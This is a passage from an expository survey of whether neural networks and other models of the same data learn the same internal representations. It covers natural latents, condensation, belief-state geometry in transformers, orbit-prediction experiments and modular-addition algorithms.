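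Applying the theorem to language models raises two further problems. First, the theorem assumes that the intermediate vectors fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A language model with a limited context has only finitely many possible inputs, so its vectors are isolated points. Second, the proof requires the two networks to have identical outputs. For language models, Nelson and colleagues use the final vectors as the outputs, and equal probabilities fix those only up to a linear map. If that map stretches some directions, the combined map between the two networks' intermediate vectors may no longer preserve distances. Using the log-ratios of the probabilities as outputs would avoid this, but the assumption about distances would then have to hold from the intermediate vectors to the log-ratios.

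The clearest test used autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of them on handwritten digits and varied how much the decoder could distort distances. The less the decoder distorted distances, the better a rigid map aligned the two compressed representations, as the theorem predicts. This held even when the reconstructions were imperfect.

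They also compared pairs of larger pretrained models. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, they measured the average error as a fraction of the largest distance between any two vectors. It was 0.150 after the best rigid map (with an overall change of scale) and 0.131 after the best linear map. The rigid map did almost as well as the linear one, so the vectors matched more closely than equal probabilities would require. But for Pythia and for an image classifier, they used the layer just before the output, so these comparisons do not test the result about earlier layers. A few outlying vectors can also make the errors look small by increasing the largest distance. The comparisons of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, used an inner layer, and rigid maps aligned it about equally well.

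Standardizing the representations after training removes some of the remaining freedom. Whitening changes the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. This undoes any stretching, such as the tenfold stretch above, so two linearly equivalent representations then differ only by a rotation or reflection. Independent component analysis then looks for the axes along which the values are as statistically independent as possible. If it finds them reliably, only the order and signs of the axes remain undetermined. In practice, it achieved 25 percent of the improvement that the best rigid map offers over matching up units for Pythia, and 40 percent for the image classifier.

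### One function, many representations

Without conditions like these, networks that compute the same function can have very different intermediate layers. Any layer splits a network into an encoder, which computes the representation, and a readout, which computes the output from it. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proved that the overall function determines a property of the representation exactly when that property is the same in every permitted split of the function, so whether a property is determined depends on which splits we permit.

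For example, consider whether a representation stays the same when we flip a photo. If the readout must be one-to-one, the representation stays the same exactly when the output does, so we can tell from the outputs alone. If the readout may ignore part of the representation, we can add a unit that records whether the photo is flipped without changing the outputs. Sevetlidis made such additions to several image classifiers. In one case, the added units recorded each image's visual style. A separate classifier trained to recognize the style from the representation improved from 67 to 100 percent accuracy, while the image classifier's predictions all stayed the same. This result is guaranteed by construction, but it shows that finding information in a representation doesn't establish that the network uses it.

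The elephant-shaped representation of Braun, Grant and Saxe is another example of this freedom. A linear network can stretch its hidden layer as long as the next layer's weights compensate, and the hidden layer can contain anything along directions that those weights ignore. This does not contradict the theorem of Nelson and colleagues, which assumes limited distortion and a one-to-one decoder. Strong stretching exceeds the distortion limit, and a decoder that ignores some directions is not one-to-one.

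Training methods can also lead to very different representations at similar accuracy. Sevetlidis trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of photos, to tell waterbirds from land birds regardless of the background. Five training methods, with ten runs each, all reached an average accuracy between 87.7 and 89.0 percent. With two classes and a linear readout, only one direction in the last layer can affect the prediction. Two methods that penalize or limit the information in the representation came close to this minimum, with variation spread over an effective 1.8 and 1.9 dimensions, while ordinary training spread it over about 36. The networks did not give identical probabilities, and their accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background ranged from 54.5 to 63.1 percent, so some of the difference may reflect different predictions. But most of those 36 dimensions cannot have contributed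 to the output.

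## When must two models of the same data share their hidden variables?

Two networks' final vectors match up to a linear map because both networks compute their probabilities from that layer in the same way. Two people, or two scientific theories, share no such readout. Two doctors may assign the same probabilities to a fever and a cough, even though one explains both symptoms by a single infection and the other explains them differently. The infection is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved variable used to explain the observed ones. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a modeler can be sure that their own latent is a function of any latent another person might choose to explain the same data. They prove that, for this guarantee, the modeler's latent must explain all the dependence between two parts of the data, and its value must be recoverable from either part alone.

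### Mediators and redundant variables

Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂, but their models contain different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. For example, the unknown bias of a die is a mediator between two of its rolls, because someone who knew the bias would learn nothing about the second roll from the first. The theorems assume that both latents are mediators.

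A variable is redundant if we can compute it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the color of a bike, which we can tell from any small patch of a photo of the bike.

Every mediator determines every redundant variable. To prove this for discrete variables, let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Let q be the probability that R equals r given a particular value of M. Given that value, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) each equal r with probability q. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, both equal r with probability q². But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, so this probability is also q. Therefore q = q², so q is 0 or 1. Once we know M, every value of R is either certain or impossible, so R is a function of M.

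A natural latent is a latent variable that is both a mediator and redundant. Any redundant variable is a function of any mediator, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. For the same reason, two natural latents for the same observables are functions of each other, so a natural latent is unique up to a one-to-one map. Minimal sufficient statistics are unique in the same sense. Again, this uniqueness does not imply that the map preserves distances or angles.

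For example, a printer makes two cards. A coin flip decides whether both are red or both are blue, and each card then gets its own random number from 1 to 4. Each card contains 3 bits of information, and they share 1 of these bits, the color.

| Possible latent | Entropy (bits) | Mediator? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | No | Yes |
| The color | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The color and an unrelated coin flip | 2 | Yes | No |
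| The whole first card | 3 | Yes | No |
| The color and both numbers | 5 | Yes | No |

The color is the natural latent, and we can compute it from every mediator in the table. If Alice's latent is the color, she knows it is a function of Bob's latent without knowing anything else about his model.

Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ can't depend on anything once we know its value. He may also use X₂, for the same reason. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could choose, it must be a function of X₁ and of X₂, so it is redundant. It is also a mediator by assumption, so it is natural. This half of the theorem relies on letting Bob choose latents that explain very little, such as the whole first card, so Wentworth and Lorell state it for the case with no further constraints on Bob's latent.

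The theorem also applies to predictors. If a representation of X₁ gives the best possible prediction of X₂, the rest of X₁ adds no information about X₂, so the representation is a mediator. A natural latent is therefore a function of every perfect predictor's representation, whether the predictor guesses the second card from the first or vice versa. If the predictors in both directions are also minimal, each stores only the natural latent.

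### When exact natural latents exist

Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent requires a deterministic constraint, a quantity we can compute from either observable, X₁ or X₂, with the same result. X₁ and X₂ must also be independent given that quantity. To check for both conditions, we draw a link between a value of X₁ and a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together. The quantity must be the same at both ends of every link, so it can differ only between groups of values that no chain of links connects. An exact natural latent exists if X₁ and X₂ are independent within each such group.

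Even rare errors can break this condition. If the printer gives the second card the wrong color 1 percent of the time, every first card can occur with every second card, so all the values form a single group and only a constant is exactly redundant. A constant doesn't explain why the colors usually match, so the cards no longer have an exact natural latent.

Some of the sequences discussed earlier do have a natural latent. In any model that generates a sequence, the current hidden state mediates between the past and the future. The causal state does too, and by definition we can compute it from the past, so it is a natural latent exactly when we can also determine it from the future. We can do this for the process with blocks of three symbols, because we can tell from a long enough future where the blocks begin and which symbol the current block has to repeat. Every generator of that process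 must therefore distinguish all five causal states, even if it is not a predictive model.

The process with the 70/30 and 60/40 generators has no natural latent between its past and its future, because a perfect predictor has to store the entire past, and the entire past can't be recovered from the future. The theorem therefore doesn't require the two generators' hidden states to match, and in this case they differ.

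### Approximate natural latents

Most of the interesting cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors, which they measure in bits. The mediation error is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ given M. The two redundancy errors are the entropy of R given X₁ and the entropy of R given X₂. The entropy of R given M is at most the sum of these three errors.

To see this, we split the uncertainty about R given M into the part that learning X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The part that remains is at most the redundancy error for X₁. The part removed is the information X₁ gives about R, given M. Since R is nearly a function of X₂, this is at most the mediation error, which is the information X₁ gives about X₂ given M, plus the redundancy error for X₂.

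For the cards with occasional misprints, let Alice's latent be the color of the first card. The first card reveals it exactly, and the second leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. So if Bob's latent is an exact mediator, knowing it leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The misprints rule out an exact natural latent but barely weaken the guarantee.

Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example is a coin whose unknown bias has a uniform prior. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each, which is the face that came up more often. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average. Most of that uncertainty comes from biases near one half, where the two medians may differ.

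If we count the larger redundancy error twice, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits.

Neither variable is a natural latent here. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them. The exact bias is not redundant, because it can't be determined exactly from either batch. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be approximately natural between two batches of 500 rolls, but the corresponding errors for this coin are not small. If we round the coin's bias to one of ten equal intervals, the rounded bias has an entropy of 3.3 bits. Each batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about it, and the batches still share about 1 bit once we know it. If Bob has a different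 latent with errors of the same size, the theorem guarantees only that each latent determines the other to within about 1.6 bits. Finer rounding would increase the redundancy errors, and coarser rounding would increase the mediation error.

The proven error bound also grows with the number of observables, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observables into a few large ones. For example, they treat 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500.

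The theorem still assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell raised this as a potential weakness in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. For example, suppose Alice believes that two 10,000-bit files are independent random strings. Bob agrees, except that he assigns a 0.1 percent chance to the second file being a copy of the first. If Alice is right, Bob's log loss is only about 0.001 bits higher than hers.

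The files are independent in Alice's model, so her natural latent is a constant. Bob can use a latent that is blank if the files are independent and otherwise contains the copied text. This is an exact mediator, and each file leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is very nearly natural. But its entropy is about 10 bits, because the copied text contains 10,000 bits and so adds a lot to the average even though copying is rare. Two modelers with almost the same predictions can therefore have very different natural latents.

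### Who divides the data?

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's research program, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan object that a simple change of variables can remove the redundancy. In their example, two particles on a line are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The position of either particle reveals this shared sign, so the sign is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its center of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other. The center of mass reveals the sign but the displacement doesn't, so the sign is no longer redundant. The two descriptions contain the same information, and neither is obviously the right one.

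Wentworth replied that there is a natural way to divide the universe into variables, because physical causes act locally. A variable that mixes the states of several distant places would be a strange choice, and agents don't usually receive their observations in that form. How we describe each place doesn't matter, since a one-to-one recoding of X₁ leaves mediation and redundancy unchanged. The critics were only partly convinced, because the center of mass of many particles is an ordinary quantity in physics that mixes all their positions.

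There are usually several reasonable ways to divide text or images. Splitting a document into halves, alternate sentences, or individual words can give different natural latents, so the guarantee holds only relative to a given division.

### Condensation

Natural latents also cover only information that every observable contains. If three cards have the same color, and the first two also have the same shape, the color alone doesn't explain why the shapes match. The shape can't be part of a natural latent for all three cards, because it can't be inferred from the third card. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* covers such cases by using several latents, each with a list of the observables it helps explain.

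Demski (2025), in the review *Condensation*, compares this to an information desk with a set of notebooks. Each visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If two questions need the same information, it should go in a notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk would fetch it twice when a visitor asks both. But if everything is in one notebook, the clerk has to fetch all of it for even the smallest question.

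In the formal version, the questions are the observables and the notebooks are the latents. Λ_B is the latent that contributes to the set B of observables. The latents that contribute to an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The conditioned score for a set A of observables is

score(A) = Σ H(Λ_B | all latents whose sets contain B and more)

where the sum covers every B that has at least one observable in common with A. The entropies are conditional because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the specific ones, so the specific ones don't need to repeat them. The score can never be less than H(X_A), the joint entropy of the observables in A. If it equals H(X_A) for every possible A, the condensation is perfect.

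In the example with three cards, each card also has its own random number from 1 to 4. The table compares three ways of organizing the information, with all figures in bits. The sorted version has one latent for the color, one for the shape, and one for each card's number.

| Cards asked about | Minimum, H(X_A) | One latent per card | One latent for everything | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
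| Third | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| First and second | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| First and third | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| All three | 8 | 11 | 8 | 8 |

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a score can exceed the minimum for two reasons. The observables in A may leave some uncertainty about the latents that contribute to them, or the latents may depend on one another in ways that the more general latents don't explain. The 4 extra bits for the first card under "one latent for everything" are leftover uncertainty, because the first card doesn't reveal the rest of that latent. The 2 extra bits for the first and second cards under "one latent per card" are unexplained dependence, because those latents have the same color and shape. Leftover uncertainty and unexplained dependence closely resemble the redundancy and mediation errors of a natural latent.

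A perfect condensation therefore exists only under two strict conditions (Gillen and Chiang, 2026, *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*). We must be able to compute each latent from any single observable it contributes to, and the latents may depend on one another only through more general latents.

### What two good condensations share

Two perfect condensations of the same observables can have different individual latents. In the sorted version, we could replace the shape with a variable that is 1 for red circles and blue squares, and 0 for blue circles and red squares. All the scores would stay the same, but we could recover the shape from the new variable only if we also knew the color.

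Eisenstat proved that the two condensations must agree on each latent together with all the more general ones above it. In the example, the color and the shape together determine the color and the new variable, and vice versa. The most general latent has nothing above it, so it is unique on its own, up to a one-to-one map.

Gillen and Chiang use this to derive the uniqueness of natural latents. Given a natural latent Λ for several observables, they make Λ the most general latent and use each observable Xᵢ as its own specific latent. The score for a set A is then H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xᵢ | Λ) over the observables in A. Since Λ is a mediator, this equals H(Λ) + H(X_A | Λ), the joint entropy of Λ and X_A. Since Λ is redundant, it adds no information to X_A, so the score is H(X_A) and the condensation is perfect. Two natural latents for the same observables therefore give two perfect condensations,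 so their most general latents must be functions of each other.

Conversely, a condensation gives us a weaker kind of natural latent. All the latents that contribute to more than one observable together form a mediator. A single observable may not reveal this mediator, but Gillen and Chiang show that we can recover it with any one of the observables missing. For the three cards, this "weak natural latent" consists of the color and the shape, which any two of the cards reveal.

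### How often condensation works

Demski points out that some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately. One example is two fair coin flips and a third symbol that records whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so any variable that we can compute from either of two observables alone must be constant. A perfect condensation could therefore have only one latent per observable. These latents would contain 3 bits in total, but the three observables together contain only 2.

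Gillen and Chiang discuss a more favorable case, with 36 points on a plane that form four clusters in two groups. Separate latents for the cluster shape, the group centers and the cluster centers give scores close to the minimum. The scores stay above the minimum because a few points don't determine the exact center of their cluster. For the same reason, condensation tends to work well when one or a few observations are enough to estimate each latent precisely.

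*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the requirement that a single observable must reveal each latent. In an "almost perfect condensation", we only need to recover a latent approximately from a sufficiently large number of the observables it contributes to. In one example, a set of dice have unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. We can learn little about either die from a single sum, but we can recover the biases from many sums. If the latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of observables, the latents of two almost perfect condensations should match one for one. Without that condition, each latent in one model is still approximately a function of a few latents in the other.

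The weaker form of agreement seems to be the best possible in some ordinary systems. In a random walk, a particle moves one step left or right at random at each moment. Its position at any time mediates between its earlier and later positions, so a modeler can use the position at one moment as a latent, then do the same for a moment in each of the two remaining stretches, and so on. If another modeler chooses different moments, the two models' latents won't match one for one. Eisenstat expects each position in one model to be roughly predictable from a few positions in the other, but leaves open whether this is the right way to understand the example.

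Condensation doesn't remove the problem of dividing the data either. Eisenstat's paper calls the observables "given variables" because, Demski explains, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme on them. Demski also questions the scoring rule. The uniqueness result depends on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag, and it is unclear whether minds or machines retrieve information this way.

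### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth developed natural latents to support a broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. The LessWrong forum's page *Natural Abstraction* divides it into two parts. The first is that, for most systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. The second is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same concepts. For example, we can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but we can learn almost nothing about the rest of the gear from the exact motion of one atom. The hypothesis predicts that people and AI systems will both track the rotation and ignore most of the atoms.

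The theorems show that if a natural latent exists, every model that explains the dependence between the observables must contain it. They don't show that such latents are common, that they are small, or that a learning system will represent them separately from everything else. Jenner and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem implied that different systems would learn the same abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper gives an informal reason to expect this: limited capacity favors storing the smallest mediator, and the need to cope with missing inputs favors tracking information that many inputs contain. But the paper doesn't prove that training produces either result.

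Jenner and colleagues also objected that the theory relied on infinite limits. An early result, the "telephone theorem", describes which information about the start of a chain of variables survives as the chain becomes infinitely long. Each variable in the chain depends only on the one before it. Information about a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but noise would wash it out long before it reached another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that finite cases were the important ones. The error bounds for natural latents now partly answer the objection, because they apply to any two observables at any distance.

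Another objection is that one latent can be a function of another without being practical to compute from it. A cryptographic one-way permutation is a one-to-one map that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If applying such a map to Alice's latent gives Bob's, the two latents contain the same information, but nobody could in practice translate Bob's into Alice's. Wentworth accepted this criticism too. Condensation has the same limitation, since its score counts how much text a clerk fetches but not how long the clerk takes to understand it.

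The hypothesis also requires concepts to be distinct. The temperature of a gear and its speed of rotation are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two. A natural latent contains all of this information and doesn't single out temperature as a concept. Condensation can separate latents that contribute to different sets of observables, but temperature and rotation both contribute to every patch of the gear, so they end up in the same latent.

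The post *Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the hypothesis that different systems will converge at all. Its discussion is mostly about a game in which agents change the pixels on a screen. One agent's goals might require it to track the top and bottom halves of the screen, while another's require it to track the outer rim and the middle square. One reply was that the hypothesis doesn't apply to these regions because they are features of the agents' goals rather than of the environment. The post's author answered that most statements of the hypothesis do predict that many systems will use similar abstractions, and asked what would count as evidence against it if such examples don't.

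Natural latents make the disagreement more precise because they depend only on the probabilities of the observables, not on an agent's goals. If the pixels are independent, the only natural latent is a constant, and the theorems don't predict which regions an agent will track. If the pixels in the top half always have the same color, that color is a natural latent between any two of them, and every model that explains why they match must contain it.

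## Where the best representation is known, do trained networks find it?

Nobody can compute the best possible representation of English text, so researchers study whether training finds the best representation in artificial tasks. In these tasks, such as predicting sequences from a generator they designed, they can derive the optimal internal state from Bayes' rule. In several of them, a linear map recovers the optimal state from a trained network's activations. In others, networks that predict almost perfectly merge states that an ideal predictor would keep separate, or they reach the same answers by different methods.

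### Belief states in a transformer

A belief state is a list of the probabilities that a generator is in each of its hidden states, given a particular history. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and outputs the symbols A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs the new state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. An observer starts with a belief of 1/3 for each state. After one A, the beliefs are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A second A would raise the first number to 0.97, while a B would change the beliefs to 0.36, 0.59 and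 0.05. Since the three numbers always sum to 1, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol. For each position in the sequence, the transformer keeps a list of 64 numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this list. For every possible input, the researchers recorded the final residual stream a and calculated the correct belief state b. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and the vector c that make Wa + c as close as possible to b. The fitted points closely reproduced the fractal.

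A regression with 64 inputs can fit many patterns, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data, it was about as accurate on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, it placed every point near the center of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

In Mess3, the correct probabilities for the next symbol determine the belief state, so the last layer of any perfect predictor must contain it, though not necessarily in linear form. The log-odds of the symbols are a linear function of the last layer, whereas the belief state is a linear function of the probabilities themselves. The relation between log-odds and probabilities is close enough to linear here that any good predictor's last layer should look somewhat like the fractal of belief states.

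A harder test used the process of two coin flips and a symbol that shows whether they differed, which Crutchfield and Ellison had also studied. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The regression failed on the final residual stream and on every other single layer, but succeeded on all the layers together. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore distinguished histories that differ only in what they imply about later symbols, although the final layer, from which it makes its prediction, did not preserve these distinctions. This evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence for Mess3, because the shuffling and the tests on new data covered only Mess3, and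 a regression on all layers has several times as many parameters.

Optimal prediction doesn't require this linear form. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It solves the coin-flip task perfectly, but no linear map recovers the belief states from it. The linear form therefore seems to come from training.

### Quantum and post-quantum models

Some processes have no classical generator with finitely many hidden states but do have a small linear model, whose state need not consist of probabilities. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) tests whether networks find these models too.

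One of their processes, the Bloch Walk, writes the symbols 0, 1, 2 and 3. A single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, is enough to generate it. The belief state consists of two numbers, u and v, which determine the probabilities of the next symbol:

- 0 has probability 0.25 + 0.069v, and 1 has probability 0.25 − 0.069v
- 2 has probability 0.25 + 0.069u, and 3 has probability 0.25 − 0.069u

Both u and v start at zero. If the first symbol is a 2, u rises to 0.27, which makes another 2 slightly more likely. If a 0 comes next, v rises to 0.27 and u falls to −0.26, so a 2 is now less likely than at the start. A network can track u and v with ordinary arithmetic. "Quantum" describes the most compact known physical system that could generate the data, not the network. Riechers and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions can grow exponentially with the number of qubits, so ordinary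 networks can't replace large quantum computers in this way.

Another process, called Moon, is "post-quantum". No finite quantum system can generate it, but a linear model with three dimensions can.

The researchers trained a transformer and three types of recurrent network, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and update a running state. All had four layers of 64 units and took eight symbols as input. Linear maps recovered the belief states of the smallest model from all four trained architectures, but were much less accurate on networks with random weights. The table shows how closely the angles between recovered belief states matched the true angles in the transformer and in one recurrent network, an LSTM. For comparison, the final column uses a classical model that uses only the last three symbols.

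| Process | Smallest generator | R² for its belief states | R² for the three-symbol model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Three classical states | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Moon | Post-quantum, three dimensions | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.36 |

For the Bloch Walk, the three-symbol model has 64 states, so its beliefs would have fit into a layer of the network. The networks instead represented the two-dimensional beliefs of the qubit. However, the three-symbol model is only an approximation, so the two models do not predict equally well.

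The test also can't distinguish between equivalent minimal models a network might have learned, because the regression allows any linear map. It would recover the beliefs of the 70/30 generator and the 60/40 generator equally well from the same network. It also can't detect extra information, because the regression can give zero weight to directions that don't help it. The result therefore shows that different architectures contain the same minimal information in linear form, but not that their representations are minimal or have the same distances. All the networks used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much separate runs of one architecture vary.

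### Several processes at once

If a process has several independent parts, its smallest linear model becomes very large. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks side by side and combined their five symbols into one of 432 possible tokens. The network received only these combined tokens, with no indication that each had five parts.

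An optimal predictor could track a joint belief about all five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or a separate belief about each process, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. If the processes are independent, the joint belief is the product of the separate ones, so both forms contain the same information. But they have different geometries, and no linear map turns the separate beliefs into the joint one.

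The transformer learned the separate form. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in the residual stream. After training, 11 were enough, while the joint belief would have needed 135. The directions for the different processes were also nearly at right angles to one another. The main network had 120 units, too few for the full joint belief, but a network with 480 units gave similar results. So when the smallest linear model was large, the network used a representation with far fewer dimensions, which required multiplying beliefs to predict combinations of future symbols.

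For the last layer, part of this follows from the readout. The log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five symbols. These sums vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each process with three symbols and three for each process with four. The theorem on final vectors then implies that the directions that affect a perfect predictor's output span at most 12 dimensions. But it does not explain why the remaining directions stayed almost empty.

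The readout doesn't explain the next experiment either, in which the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so the correct beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and representing them separately loses information. At every noise level tested, the networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise, they stayed close to that form. With more noise, they slowly expanded and recovered some of the lost information, so for a time these networks used a geometry that gives worse predictions than the one they later learned.

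Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less clearly. Small networks of the simplest type also needed about 10 dimensions, but wider ones and some LSTMs spread their activations over more.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to sequences produced by interacting agents. By the end of training, a linear map recovered the beliefs about each of two agents with an R² of at least 0.998. But the R² was already 0.83 before training, because even random weights preserve a lot of information about a short input. A high R² is therefore weak evidence of learning unless we compare it with an untrained network's. Regression also can't show whether the network uses these beliefs. The experiments tested this with "belief patching", which changes the part of the activations that encodes a belief and checks whether the predictions change accordingly. The results indicate that the network does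 use them.

### Planetary orbits

An astronomer can predict where a planet will be without knowing why it moves that way. Johannes Kepler did so in the 17th century by describing orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits learns something closer to Kepler's description or to Newton's law.

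Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planet and its sun, so they took these quantities to be the true state.

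They tested how the network extends a small amount of new data, rather than looking for the Newtonian state in its activations. They created 100 small data sets whose labels were linear functions of the state, and trained the network further on each. A network that organizes orbits by their Newtonian state should give similar labels to orbits with similar states. This network often gave different labels to orbits with nearly the same state, and similar labels to orbits with very different states.

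They also trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's. The search found the correct law every time when it used the predictions of a model that received the true state as input.

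This is evidence about which functions the network learns easily, not about which information it contains. Some of the information may be missing for a good reason. A light planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, so its orbit carries almost no information about that mass, and an optimal predictor of orbits doesn't need to represent it. The force on the planet, however, is proportional to its mass. The missing mass can't fully explain the wrong formulas, because the positions determine r and the formulas also had the wrong dependence on r.

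In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialized vector, so the network had to learn which bins are next to each other. It did so only roughly, since the best linear map from these vectors to the coordinates had an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate accurate distances or forces.

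Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. During training, they added noise to the past positions to make the networks robust to their own small errors. They varied how many past positions a network could use, and measured how well a linear map could recover the force and the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
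|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks given only two positions looked Newtonian, and those given long histories looked Keplerian. Both types had the information needed to calculate the force, because the sun's mass was the same in every simulation and the force therefore depended only on the planet's current position, which every network received. The networks differed in what a linear map could read out, which is a difference in geometry. This suggests that they also used different algorithms, but linear readouts can't establish that.

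The Keplerian networks also made better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. In this setting, selecting for better prediction would favor Kepler's description over Newton's. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with a Newtonian representation would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

### When networks merge states

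Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on the board game Othello, using transformers and four kinds of recurrent or related networks. After training on lists of moves, each network's top prediction was a legal move about 90 percent of the time. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that tracks the board should treat them alike when it learns a new task. The trained transformer scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71.

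The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. This is evidence about the partition, because the networks seem to merge inputs with different futures. But the merging may be limited to the later layers. In the coin-flip experiment of Shai and colleagues, the last layer also lost distinctions that all the layers together preserved.

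*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes another coarse representation. In 45 trained transformers, observing the effects of a hidden cause shifted the residual stream along a direction that tracked the belief about that cause. The correct belief takes five values, depending on what the evidence favors and how much there is. Right after the attention step, the position along this direction took only three values, one for evidence in favor, one for evidence against, and zero for conflicting evidence. So the position doesn't reflect the amount of evidence, although the networks could store it elsewhere.

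### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Each network learned a vector for every number, and in the networks they analyzed in detail, these vectors lay on circles. On each circle, the number a is at the angle wa, where w is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency.

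Neel Nanda and colleagues found that some networks add the two angles, which gives the point at the angle w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues later named this the Clock algorithm. They found that other networks average the two points instead, and named this the Pizza algorithm.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both equal 4. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line through 2 and 8, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by checking which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers, such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the center of the clock, where all the lines meet. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

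The score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

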